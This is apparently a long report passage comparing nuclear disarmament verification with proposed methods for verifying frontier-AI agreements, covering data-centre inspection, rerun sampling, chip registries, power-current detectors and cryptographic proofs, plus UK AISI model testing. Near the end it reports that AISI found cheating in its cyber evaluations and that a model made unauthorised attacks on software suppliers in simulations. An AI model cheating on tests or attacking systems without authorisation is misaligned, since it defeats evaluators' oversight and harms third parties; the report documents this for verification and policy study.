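| The Partnership | 30 countries and the European Union in 2024, including three nuclear-weapon states | Unclassified procedures, and exercises with surrogates | Any host can refuse access to its sites |
| Second UN group, 2022–2023 | 25 experts, from all five nuclear-weapon states and 20 other countries | Working papers and presentations | Any one expert |
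| New UN group, from 2027 | 21 experts chosen by the Secretary-General | Existing knowledge and whatever states volunteer | No single expert, since dissenting views go into the report |
| NPT review conference | 191 parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states | National reports and working papers | Any party |
| Prohibition treaty conference | The treaty's parties, none of them nuclear-armed | No member's arsenal, since none has one | Non-members cannot block decisions but can ignore them |

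Smaller groups of states have worked with objects closer to a real weapon. Britain and the United States have measured actual warheads, the Quad has used a bomb casing, the Partnership has used surrogates, and the UN groups have worked only on paper. Article I of the NPT partly explains this pattern, as do trust between allies and the difficulty of arranging access for a large group.

A majority at the United Nations can therefore decide what experts study, but it cannot make a state open a dismantlement plant to inspectors. Two papers for a 2025 meeting to prepare for the NPT conference show how far apart states are on who should have a say in verification. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, wanted legally binding arrangements with the IAEA for material removed from weapons, and a standing committee to monitor and verify the nuclear-weapon states' disarmament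 steps. China wrote that the "relevant parties" should negotiate and agree on specific verification measures. If the relevant parties are only the states that own the weapons, other countries will take part in an inspection only when the owners invite them, as Britain invited Norway.

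## Has the research advanced disarmament or taken its place?

Egypt voted for the new UN expert group in autumn 2025, but its delegate then warned that work on verification could become another distraction from disarmament or a pretext for nuclear-weapon states to delay it, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Nearly twenty years after Britain and Norway began their joint research, no treaty uses its methods and some arsenals are growing, so Egypt's concern deserves an answer.

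### Research in place of reductions

Critics say that verification research lets a government appear to be working on disarmament while it keeps or enlarges its arsenal. Britain is a good test case, because no other nuclear-weapon state has made such research so central to its disarmament diplomacy. In 2007 its foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said she wanted the country to be a "disarmament laboratory". Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, a study for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, asked whether it had become one. Plant, who worked at the Royal United Services Institute in London, knew the research well, having presented the British and Norwegian information barrier to the International Partnership with Høibråten in 2016.

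Part of Plant's evidence is timing. In March 2007 Parliament voted on keeping Trident, Britain's submarine-based nuclear force. The Labour government won with opposition support, but more than a quarter of Labour MPs voted against it. Joint research with Norway began that year, and Plant argues that verification gave Labour's leaders something to offer the party's nuclear sceptics. He calls this explanation "rather cynical" and doesn't think it is the whole truth. He thinks the ministers responsible were reluctant to keep the weapons and would have preferred a safe way to do without them.

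Britain's budget for this research is harder to excuse. Plant estimates that it was £2–3 million a year, which he puts at less than 0.01 percent of the cost of the country's nuclear weapons programme. He seems to have compared one year of research with ten years of the weapons programme, for which he gives a figure of more than £40 billion. The annual share is 0.05 to 0.075 percent, which is still tiny. The United States gave about $5 million a year to university researchers alone. Britain funded technical research outside government only through subcontracts from the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), and it seems not to have involved the military unit that carries out its existing arms control commitments.

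Britain did much more work with the United States than with Norway, and for years it kept quiet about the American work. The project with Norway had greater diplomatic value and got the publicity, which supports the critics. But a government interested only in appearances would have had little reason to do work it didn't publicize.

Britain reduced its arsenal during these years, but nobody verified the cuts. Plant expected verification to matter more to British diplomacy as the government ran out of reductions it was willing to make, and he warned that the government might one day decide it needed more warheads. In March 2021 a government review raised the ceiling on the stockpile to 260 warheads. The government had previously planned to reduce the stockpile to 180 by the mid-2020s.

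Plant's verdict is a "mixed scorecard". His evidence shows that diplomacy took priority over technical progress for most of the programme's life. It does not show that Britain would have disarmed further without the research, so it does not establish that the research took the place of disarmament. The 2021 increase shows that years of verification research do not necessarily stop a government from enlarging its arsenal.

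### A reason to wait

If verification is an unsolved problem, a nuclear-weapon state can say that it must wait for a solution before disarming. The United Nations experts, who included officials from all five nuclear-weapon states, tried to rule out this argument in 2023. They agreed that verification work is "not a prerequisite to progress on nuclear disarmament" and should not become an end in itself.

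In its broad 2025 resolution on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the General Assembly described risk reduction (measures against accidents and miscalculation) as "neither a substitute nor a prerequisite" for disarmament. It attached no such warning to verification, and called support for verification and training "an effective step" towards the aims of Article VI of the NPT. A nuclear-weapon state could use those words to present a workshop as progress on its treaty obligation.

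Some defenders also make verification a condition for progress on disarmament, which the UN experts rejected. The European Leadership Network's *The politics of nuclear disarmament verification* (2024) responds to the charge that verification work is a distraction by calling effective verification "a necessary prerequisite" for eventual progress. It argues that states that rely on nuclear weapons will not keep reducing them unless they can see that others are complying.

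The non-aligned states do not accept that disarmament has to wait for new methods. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *Verification* (2025) credits the IAEA with the ability to verify disarmament agreements. The group wants nuclear-weapon states to place all their nuclear facilities under full IAEA safeguards, partly to provide baseline data for disarmament. It also wants a mandatory mechanism to check whether those states have kept a 2010 commitment on declaring surplus weapon material. Egypt likewise said in 2025 that existing experience and the IAEA could already meet the need for verification.

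This position is strong on nuclear material, because the IAEA has decades of practice in accounting for plutonium and uranium, and much of what the group wants needs political consent more than new methods. But the paper does not explain how inspectors would confirm that material came from a warhead, or how they would work in a plant that still services weapons. The joint research is trying to solve those problems.

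Earlier cases also weaken the argument for waiting. South Africa disarmed before inspectors arrived, and Britain's cuts and the 2002 US-Russian treaty had no verification. Some next steps would not require measuring warheads either. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* suggests a freeze on strategic launchers, which states could monitor largely with their own satellites and other intelligence. A government can reasonably cite unsolved verification as an obstacle to giving up its last warheads, but not as a reason to refuse a limit on missiles.

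Russia argued in *Российский вклад в доклад Генсекретаря ООН 80-й сессии ГА ООН*, its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, that work on practical methods is premature until states know what a treaty will require. In Russia's view, each agreement needs its own checks, and negotiators should not settle them separately from the rest of the agreement. This would explain why Russia voted against the new expert group. The United States cited cost as the reason for its own vote. Its delegate added that the real obstacle to disarmament was the failure of China and Russia to engage in arms control, not a shortage of working groups.

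Russia is right that a treaty determines many of the details, such as how quickly a host must open a bunker. But Russian scientists at Sarov built and demonstrated an information barrier without a treaty that called for one, so Russia itself has found such work worth doing in advance. Together, the two objections could also produce a deadlock in which some governments will not disarm until verification is ready and others will not prepare verification until they are negotiating disarmament.

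### Who decides what is secret?

In every joint project, the host has decided what information to withhold from its visitors. A partner without nuclear weapons cannot tell whether a refusal protects a weapon design or only saves the host trouble, because checking would require seeing the withheld information. Russia concludes from this that joint work must either be an unrealistic imitation of verification or risk leaks. Some of the UN experts in 2023 also argued that people without access to classified information could not contribute meaningfully to an effective system.

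Norwegian participants have given a partial reply. They told Plant that the 2010 exercise in Britain was a turning point because it convinced them that the security and proliferation problems their British colleagues kept raising were genuine. Their testimony has some value because they had good reason to be sceptical. But their conviction was closer to trust than to confidence based on evidence, since they were judging the behaviour of people they had worked with for years, in a building that had never held a warhead.

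A better reply is that much of the work does not depend on secret information. When the information barrier project ended in 2016, Britain and Norway published the complete design, the code, their studies of how to authenticate the software, and the performance data. Other scientists then looked for faults and found some. Russia's two possibilities, imitation or leak, leave out much useful research, such as measuring unclassified plutonium with a published instrument. They do describe the last stage fairly well, when someone has to try the instrument on a real warhead.

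The non-aligned states accept the need for some secrecy. In the same 2025 paper, they complain about leaks of safeguards information and ask the IAEA to protect it better. But a safeguards agreement binds both the state and the agency, whereas the host of a warhead exercise sets the rules alone. A treaty could reduce this imbalance by including inspectors from a rival nuclear-weapon state, who would know roughly which warhead information is genuinely secret. Norway would still have to take someone's word that a refusal was justified, but it would not have to rely on the host alone.

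Control over secrets may also give the host influence over what a project produces. In 2016 the Quad intended to provide a "model verification protocol", a draft of the rules for an inspection. By 2018 it was offering "model verification strategies". Plant suspects, from the wording alone, that Britain and the United States were more comfortable with the vaguer promise, while Norway and Sweden would have valued the protocol more.

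### Practice among friends

All four members of the Quad now belong to NATO, and most exercises have assumed a host that wants the inspection to succeed. American and Russian laboratories have worked together on instruments, but without partners from non-nuclear-weapon states. Britain held at least one technical exchange with China's nuclear weapons laboratory, at Mianyang, before the 2015 NPT conference. Plant found almost nothing public about the exchange except the place, and assumed there had been no further meetings.

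Defenders of the research can point to the success of NORSAR, a large array of seismometers in south-eastern Norway. Norway and the United States agreed to build it when the NPT was new, to help monitor a future ban on nuclear tests. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that when scientists compared NORSAR's recordings with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War, they found that it had detected every test. But NORSAR did not need Soviet cooperation, because seismic waves cross borders. A rival's attitude matters far more for warhead inspections, which can take place only if the host state allows them.

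Exercises among friendly participants are still informative, especially when they go wrong. If cooperative teams at Jülich could lose track of an unsealed container, hostile teams could too. Successes are less reliable evidence because goodwill may have contributed to them.

### What the test-ban experts achieved

Supporters of early research say that ready-made tools will shorten later negotiations. In the European External Action Service's *EU joint reply to UNGA Resolution 79/240* (2025), the European Union asked for a "toolbox" from which the parties to any future agreement could choose. The best precedent is the work done by a group of scientists before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. With this in mind, VERTIC planned consultations in four regions in 2017 on a similar group for disarmament, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019).

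Technical work on a test ban began long before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva outlined a system for monitoring a complete ban. Corden writes that later studies found underground tests harder to monitor than the experts had expected, and the 1963 test ban treaty left underground testing legal. Yet Richards and Zavales, in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, conclude that the most important technical issues were all apparent by then.

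In July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study seismic monitoring. Console's *The GSE Story* mentions two papers on the subject that Sweden, a non-nuclear-weapon state, had submitted that March. The group first reviewed research, then designed a network and eventually tested it at full scale. It finished its thirty-second session, which lasted two weeks, in August 1991, according to its progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). The new UN group on disarmament verification will have four two-week sessions.

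Negotiations on the treaty opened in January 1994 (Acronym Institute, *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). The mandate, which the Acronym Institute also reproduces, instructed negotiators to take the experts' work into account. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996. Less than three years is quick for an agreement with a worldwide monitoring system, so the experts' preparation probably saved time, although nobody can know how long the talks would have taken without it.

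The experts' work did not bring the test-ban talks forward. They had been at work for more than 17 years when negotiations began, and even then France and China had domestic reasons to prevent a conclusion before 1996. The Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) notes that the treaty has still not entered into force. Nine states that must ratify it have not done so, and the United States told the UN committee in 2025 that it was not pursuing ratification. Although the monitoring system detects tests well, Israel, which shares data from its own seismic stations, still lists gaps in the system, especially in the Middle East, among its considerations for ratifying.

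The test-ban experts also had advantages that warhead researchers lack. They could study recordings of real nuclear explosions and often collect them from another country. Both superpowers belonged to the conference that set up the group, so rivals took part from the start.

The evidence from other weapons is mixed. Britain reported in 1990 on practice inspections at its own government sites, before negotiators had finished the Chemical Weapons Convention. Plant traces the AWE's first real experience of verification to such an exercise. The convention later came into force and allows short-notice inspections. Britain was also a leading supporter of inspections under the biological weapons treaty, but the negotiations to add them collapsed. The Trilateral Initiative's method went unused after the United States and Russia lost interest. In these cases, preparation achieved little unless governments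 wanted an agreement.

### People and expectations

The claim that trained people outlast political pauses has better support. In 1972, Sweden's defence research institute, which had worked on a Swedish bomb, began providing technical support for disarmament negotiations. VERTIC's *Science a force multiplier for disarmament* (2019) reports that many of its former weapon researchers moved to the new work, and that the institute's successor still joins verification exercises. One of the institute's scientists, Ola Dahlman, chaired the group of test-ban experts from 1982 to 1996 and then led verification work at the test-ban treaty's preparatory commission until 2006, according to the Asan Institute's *Asan Plenum*. Norway has similar continuity, since NORSAR staff belonged to the test-ban group and NORSAR later joined the work with Britain.

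The Swedish and Norwegian record suggests that training people before there is something definite to verify has practical value, though some of the UN experts in 2023 saw none. The scientists in those countries, however, worked for institutes with steady funding and other duties. A workshop every few years would not keep a team together for two decades, and in 2019 Plant thought arms control was barely viable as a career in Britain.

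Supporters also hope taking part changes what both sides think possible. Dahlman cites the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, which argued that scientific cooperation could build trust and so help create the political conditions for disarmament. The joint research provides some evidence for this. In the early years people questioned whether Britain and Norway could work together without breaching the NPT. By 2019 many took such cooperation for granted, and Plant credits the UK–Norway Initiative with the change.

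The clearest change of mind was among Norwegians who came to accept British concerns about secrecy. There is much less evidence that the nuclear-weapon states changed their positions. When Britain planned a new facility for assembling and dismantling warheads, it promised only to consider how the design "might help to facilitate" future verification. Plant wants Britain to treat verification as a core requirement for new warheads and facilities, publish its unclassified research in one place, and explain which possible treaties the programme is meant to serve. He suggests that Norway, Sweden and Finland decide how far to cooperate based on whether Britain takes these steps. Britain's next warhead could remain in service into the last quarter of this century, so a facility designed without regard for inspection could obstruct verification for decades.

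## Which of these methods carry over to frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No treaty limits their development yet, but researchers have begun to work out how inspectors could check compliance with one, and several have borrowed from nuclear arms control. In an early and fairly hopeful comparison, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) thought that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying an AI agreement by inspecting chips would be no worse than those that states had already managed in nuclear arms control. The preparation would be substantial, because someone would have to develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and states would have to set up a limited first system that they could later expand.

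### What inspectors would check, and what a host would protect

Companies create a frontier model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a huge set of numbers called the model's weights. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers three goals for inspectors: locating the chips, confirming that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that test results for a model are authentic. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add examples of rules that governments might want, such as safety tests before wide release, a halt to work on models that pose unmanageable risks, and limits on models specialised for military purposes. In their scheme, inspectors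 would have to confirm four things:

1. Declared data centres did the work that their operators declared.
2. That work complied with the rules.
3. The same data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. No large data centre or collection of chips is missing from the declaration.

The first item concerns correctness and the last two concern completeness, as with a declaration of warheads. The second has no close parallel in counting warheads, because an honestly declared model may still break the rules. Baker and colleagues define large-scale work as what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, and their scheme mostly excludes smaller projects. They also doubt that any fixed limit could last indefinitely, because better chips and algorithms keep reducing what a developer needs to reach a given capability.

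The host would want to protect the weights, the training methods, the training data, customers' conversations and any military use. A leak of the weights could be worse than a leak of a warhead design, because a country that copies the weights has the model, while building a warhead from a design still requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Many of these secrets belong to companies, so an agreement would have to satisfy their lawyers as well as the government's security officials.

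### Managed access at a data centre

On-site inspection is the easiest method to transfer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 proposed mechanisms and puts physical inspection among those that states could use now. Inspectors could count chips, compare the cabling with the plans and watch who enters the building.

A data centre is in some ways easier to open to inspectors than a weapons plant, because someone walking between racks of computers sees very little of what is stored on them. In Field Test 34, by contrast, inspectors worked out classified facts from tools and empty containers. The host of a data centre would still have to stop visitors from connecting anything to the computers. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),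 suggests that hosts require inspection teams to be made up of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. That would also help with the worry at Jülich that someone might have bribed or coerced an inspector.

Inspectors also learn little from looking at the racks, because the same racks can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre, contrasts this with the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use. An inspector looking for sarin checks whether the substance is present, while an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Uranium is a fairer comparison because it fuels reactors as well as bombs, but inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and there is no such simple scale for how dangerous a model is.

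Inspection findings also go out of date much faster for AI than for warheads. A sealed warhead container should be the same after six months, but a data centre can start a different job minutes after the inspectors leave, and its software may change every week. AMC Insights therefore recommends continuous monitoring, with inspections as a backup.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

The closest counterpart to an information barrier is an isolated computer that repeats some of the declared work and reveals only whether it was as declared. Cankaya proposes a system that would work roughly like this:

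1. Devices on the data centre's cables compute hashes of the data going in and out, the same kind of code that protected the camera footage at Jülich.
2. The inspector receives only the hashes. The host keeps the data, with a log of what the chips were doing.
3. The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The host feeds the matching data into an isolated group of computers inside its own building.
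5. These computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the computation and apply the agreed tests.
6. Both sides receive the same short result, which might only identify the records that failed.

The paper cites TRIS, the radiation instrument used in LETTERPRESS and the second Jülich exercise, as a precedent for keeping the evidence in a closed box. Digital evidence has an important advantage over radiation measurements, because checking a file against its hash gives a definite result, while neutron counts vary at random. The host also has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the inspector will choose.

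Rerunning a computation exactly takes more care because AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. The same model can therefore produce slightly different answers to the same question. Cankaya argues that the host can avoid this by recording the chip type, the software versions, how it divided the work and how many requests it processed together. A proof of concept reproduced a small model's results exactly, but the software was not built for speed.

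Random sampling works better here than it does for warheads. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is approximately

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the records are false, 300 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, whether there are a hundred thousand records or a billion. Ipindovia had to open 225 of 500 warheads for the same chance of catching one of 5 dummies. Cheating on a scale that matters would also tend to leave many false records, while a hidden warhead is a single object. As with warheads, these odds assume perfect checks and cover only what is in the records.

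Deciding whether the work complied with the rules is harder than reproducing it. The isolated computers could confirm that a model got a certain score on a safety test, but the score is only as informative as the test. A green light on the British and Norwegian device was similarly limited by the measurement behind it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

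Cankaya points out that a malicious device could leak one bit of information by failing on purpose, even if it gives only short answers. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate. They would also need a procedure for telling a technical fault from cheating, as nuclear negotiators do for when inspection equipment shows a red light.

According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has already piloted confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. All the participants were cooperating, so the pilot is stronger evidence that such tests can be run than that they would withstand a hostile government.

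### Whose chips can both sides trust?

An AI chip is much harder to authenticate than a nuclear instrument. The circuit that Kowitt and colleagues built has about 500 parts, whereas Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors. Taking randomly chosen copies home to examine would therefore help little.

Many chips already have relevant security features. Secure boot is meant to let a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing is meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's owner, and to provide a signature showing which program produced a result. Baker and colleagues list Nvidia, Huawei and Google among the companies that have built or announced versions, but think existing ones are probably hackable. Ansari notes that researchers repeatedly found weaknesses in an earlier Intel system, and considers the versions on AI chips better suited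 to checking a single chip than a training run on thousands. Companies developed these features mainly to protect customers of cloud services, and a rival government is a much more capable opponent.

Cankaya argues that AI researchers should stop trying to make a complex processor that two rivals both trust, because after three decades arms control researchers had not produced mutually trusted electronics beyond very minimal chips. Instead, the host and the inspector would each install their own computers, preferably with a third set from another party. All the computers would receive the same data, and a result would leave the room only if all the computers produced the same one. Both sides would still have to trust the parts that carry the data, but these could be simple optical components, such as fused glass fibres that split a beam of light.

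This is a good answer to the old dispute over who checks the device last, because neither side has to rely on the other's computer. But it exposes the host's secrets to the inspector's computer, so protecting them depends on controlling what leaves the room. An inspector could steal something useful with far less information than a host would need to hide a large training run.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to the devices on the cables. The host gets a copy of every hash sent to the inspector and can recompute it to confirm that the device is sending nothing else. The team has published a design but no working device. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. The design assumes that someone else secures the building and does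 not cover undeclared data centres.

The two sides of an AI agreement would also need to authenticate the inspection software, and far more often than in a warhead inspection. The British and Norwegian team could spend years studying one short program. For AI, the two sides would have to review and sign each new version, or keep using an old one while the models changed.

### Measuring computation from outside

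*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harm in advance. Computation emits nothing like plutonium's gamma rays, whose energies are the same in every country, but chips do use electricity in different patterns for different kinds of work.

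*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether an observer could use those patterns. A coil recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing to an AI chip while it was idle, training a model or running one (inference). Kimpson fitted a detector only to the permitted activities, idling and inference, so it needed no examples of forbidden work. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

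These results are impressive for such a simple sensor, but monitoring a whole data centre would be harder. If each of 10,000 chips had its own detector with the same false alarm rate, there would be more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm, but inspectors would still need to combine readings before accusing anyone.

The detector also has its own initialisation problem. Kimpson found that if the recording used to define permitted work is not genuine, the detector can miss hidden training without giving any sign of a fault. Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that a chip was training something, and could not distinguish a medical model from a weapon.

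### Following chips, and losing track of weights

Chips are the part of AI most like a warhead, because they are physical objects that few factories can make. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen plants produced the more advanced types in 2023. A registry could give each chip an identifier and track it from the factory to its destruction. Ansari thinks this requires engineering work but no fundamental research.

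A chip could also help confirm its own location. A server at a known place sends it a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip answering is no more than 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years. The method depends on the chip's identifying key staying secret.

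Seals and cameras could protect chips as they do warhead containers, though inspectors would have far more objects to follow. Losing a few chips would matter much less than losing a few warheads. But if a state had a million chips and the registry missed 1 percent of them, the missing 10,000 would be enough for large-scale work as Baker and colleagues define it. A registry would also have to find chips that companies sold before it existed, and it would miss any that their owners did not report.

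Large hidden data centres should be easier to find than hidden warheads, since they use a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared sensors may detect. But the operator could spread the chips over many sites. Nuclear history suggests taking this risk seriously. The IAEA's earlier system repeatedly missed undeclared sites, although Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems.

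Chain of custody fails almost completely for model weights, because someone can copy them without changing the original or breaking a seal. Nuclear inspectors can compare the plutonium that entered a room with the plutonium that left, because plutonium can't be copied. If a state promised to delete a model, inspectors could watch it erase one copy without knowing whether others existed. AI proposals therefore have good reason to concentrate on chips, which a state needs in large numbers to train a new model or offer an existing one to millions of people. Monitoring chips does little to stop a small group from running a stolen copy.

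### Proofs about computation

In principle, zero-knowledge proofs suit AI better than warheads, because the original mathematics describes computations. Physicists had to invent preloaded detectors and secret foils to imitate these proofs for warheads. With AI, a host could commit to a model's weights and then prove, without revealing them, that this model produced a particular answer.

The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one powerful chip to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Proving everything a company's models do would therefore be infeasible. Proving a random sample is more practical, since a hundred chips could produce a thousand of these proofs in a little over two hours.

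Proofs work with whole numbers, so they would have to imitate the rounding on AI chips to match the original result exactly. Nobody has yet found an efficient way to do this. Most systems also require the host to reveal the model's architecture, which may be a trade secret.

It is harder to prove how a model was trained than how it produced a single answer. Ansari describes one approach in which the developer saves the weights at intervals and the inspector reruns some of the steps between them on computers that both sides trust. This method still needs research. A proof also cannot reveal a computation that the developer never recorded, just as the Warhead Passport cannot reveal an entry that the host never made.

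### What is ready to use

| Method | What exists | What remains a prototype or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Inspection practice from other treaties | Agreed rules for a frontier data centre |
| Rerunning declared work | Exact reruns of a small model, and a pilot of confidential tests | Devices on the cables and a jointly controlled group of computers |
| Trusted chips | Commercial security features | Versions that a rival government would trust |
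| Outside sensors | Facility power meters, and one experiment with chip current | Reliable monitoring of a whole data centre |
| Chain of custody | Billing records and customs data | A chip registry and routine location checks |
| Cryptographic proofs | Demonstrations on models of up to 13 billion weights | Affordable proofs for frontier models and their training |

Published assessments differ mainly in how much weight they give to tools that could be built but do not yet exist. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount, use and location of computing power among what inspectors could verify now or soon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, while others would need major investment. Ansari is more cautious and finds that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are also the least mature.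 The table supports Ansari's finding for any agreement that lets rival states continue training under limits. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research and testing.

A simpler agreement could come sooner. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in checking that data centres only run approved models and do no training. That is probably easier than checking that a training run stayed within a limit, though Lui warns against putting all the effort into it. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes starting with regular, independently audited reports on how companies divide their computing power between research and customers. These reports would give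 auditors practice, but the audits would need strong technical checks before a rival government relied on them.

People could also provide evidence before the instruments are ready. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence, none of which requires new technology. It is unclear how well these would work against a government that picked a small, loyal team.

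Waiting for chips that reliably measure their own use could take most of a decade. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years before enough are in service. During that time more countries may learn to make advanced chips, which would make a registry harder to enforce.

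## What part could states outside the AI lead take?

American companies have the most capable AI models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. No other state has a leading developer of its own, but many have other relevant strengths. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. Gulf states are building large data centres. Britain is home to the American-owned Google DeepMind and has a government institute that tests models. Norway and Switzerland have little of this hardware, but other governments are used to having them host talks and act as go-betweens.

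Unlike non-nuclear-weapon states, countries outside the AI lead have not promised to stay out of the competition, and several would like to catch up. A leading state therefore has commercial as well as security reasons to limit what inspectors from those countries see.

### Testing with the developer's permission

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes a test of three OpenAI models on an imitation company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result shows what the models could do rather than what the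 public could get from them. Outside testers can rarely disable these safeguards without the developer's help.

Developers give that help voluntarily. Hersey (2025), in *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*, reports that no regulation required them to share unreleased models. AISI's director thought they did so to learn about dangers in their own software. In July 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI had early access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) adds that Narayan did not rule out a law. But a British law would have the most force over models offered in Britain, and a company could avoid it by not offering its models there.

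A developer can refuse access, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the refusal raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

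The American government can also be an obstacle. Later that month, news emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. An official explained that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, and that these were American companies (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). In June the administration had already gone further and barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models. Anthropic took both offline days after unveiling them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

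Washington dropped the September request within weeks. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers can now share models with Britain without going against the administration, but they don't have to. Narayan was confident that access would continue, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Norway was in a similar position when it inspected a British site in 2010, but it needed the consent of only one government, whereas AISI needs the company to agree and the American government not to object.

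AISI's freedom to publish is harder to establish. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary, and its *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes an agreement on shared data and joint publications. These descriptions don't settle whether a developer can prevent AISI from publishing a finding. AISI has nonetheless published results that developers would not welcome. It found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, and reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This suggests considerable freedom, although readers cannot know what AISI left out.

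AISI also has a version of the initialisation problem. It can test the model it receives, but the developer might release a different version or keep a stronger one for its own use. To find out, AISI would need access to the developer's computers as well as its models.

### When several institutes test together

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test AI models jointly and share access to them. By the end of that year they had published joint pre-release tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. In July 2026 they reported on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

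More countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on good testing practice. Its founding members in 2024 included Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, but not China. An international exercise in 2025 tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats.

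The closest nuclear parallel is the campaign at Mol, where ten teams brought instruments to measure the same kinds of material. If two institutes run the same test on the same AI model and get different scores, they learn that the test is unreliable before a treaty depends on it. But these institutes were not checking whether anyone had broken a rule, and most of them belong to friendly governments.

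Joint testing also spreads skills. Australia signed an agreement with Britain in May 2026 while still setting up its own institute. The agreement's aims include sharing expertise on AI risks and on the best ways to test systems, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Germany and Britain issued a joint statement on AI safety and security in June 2026.

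The United States does not depend on any of these partners. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the US testing centre has agreements with five leading companies and has run more than 40 evaluations. A British test gives Washington a useful second opinion. AISI's published results matter more to governments without their own access, since they may be the only evidence that doesn't come from the developer or its government.

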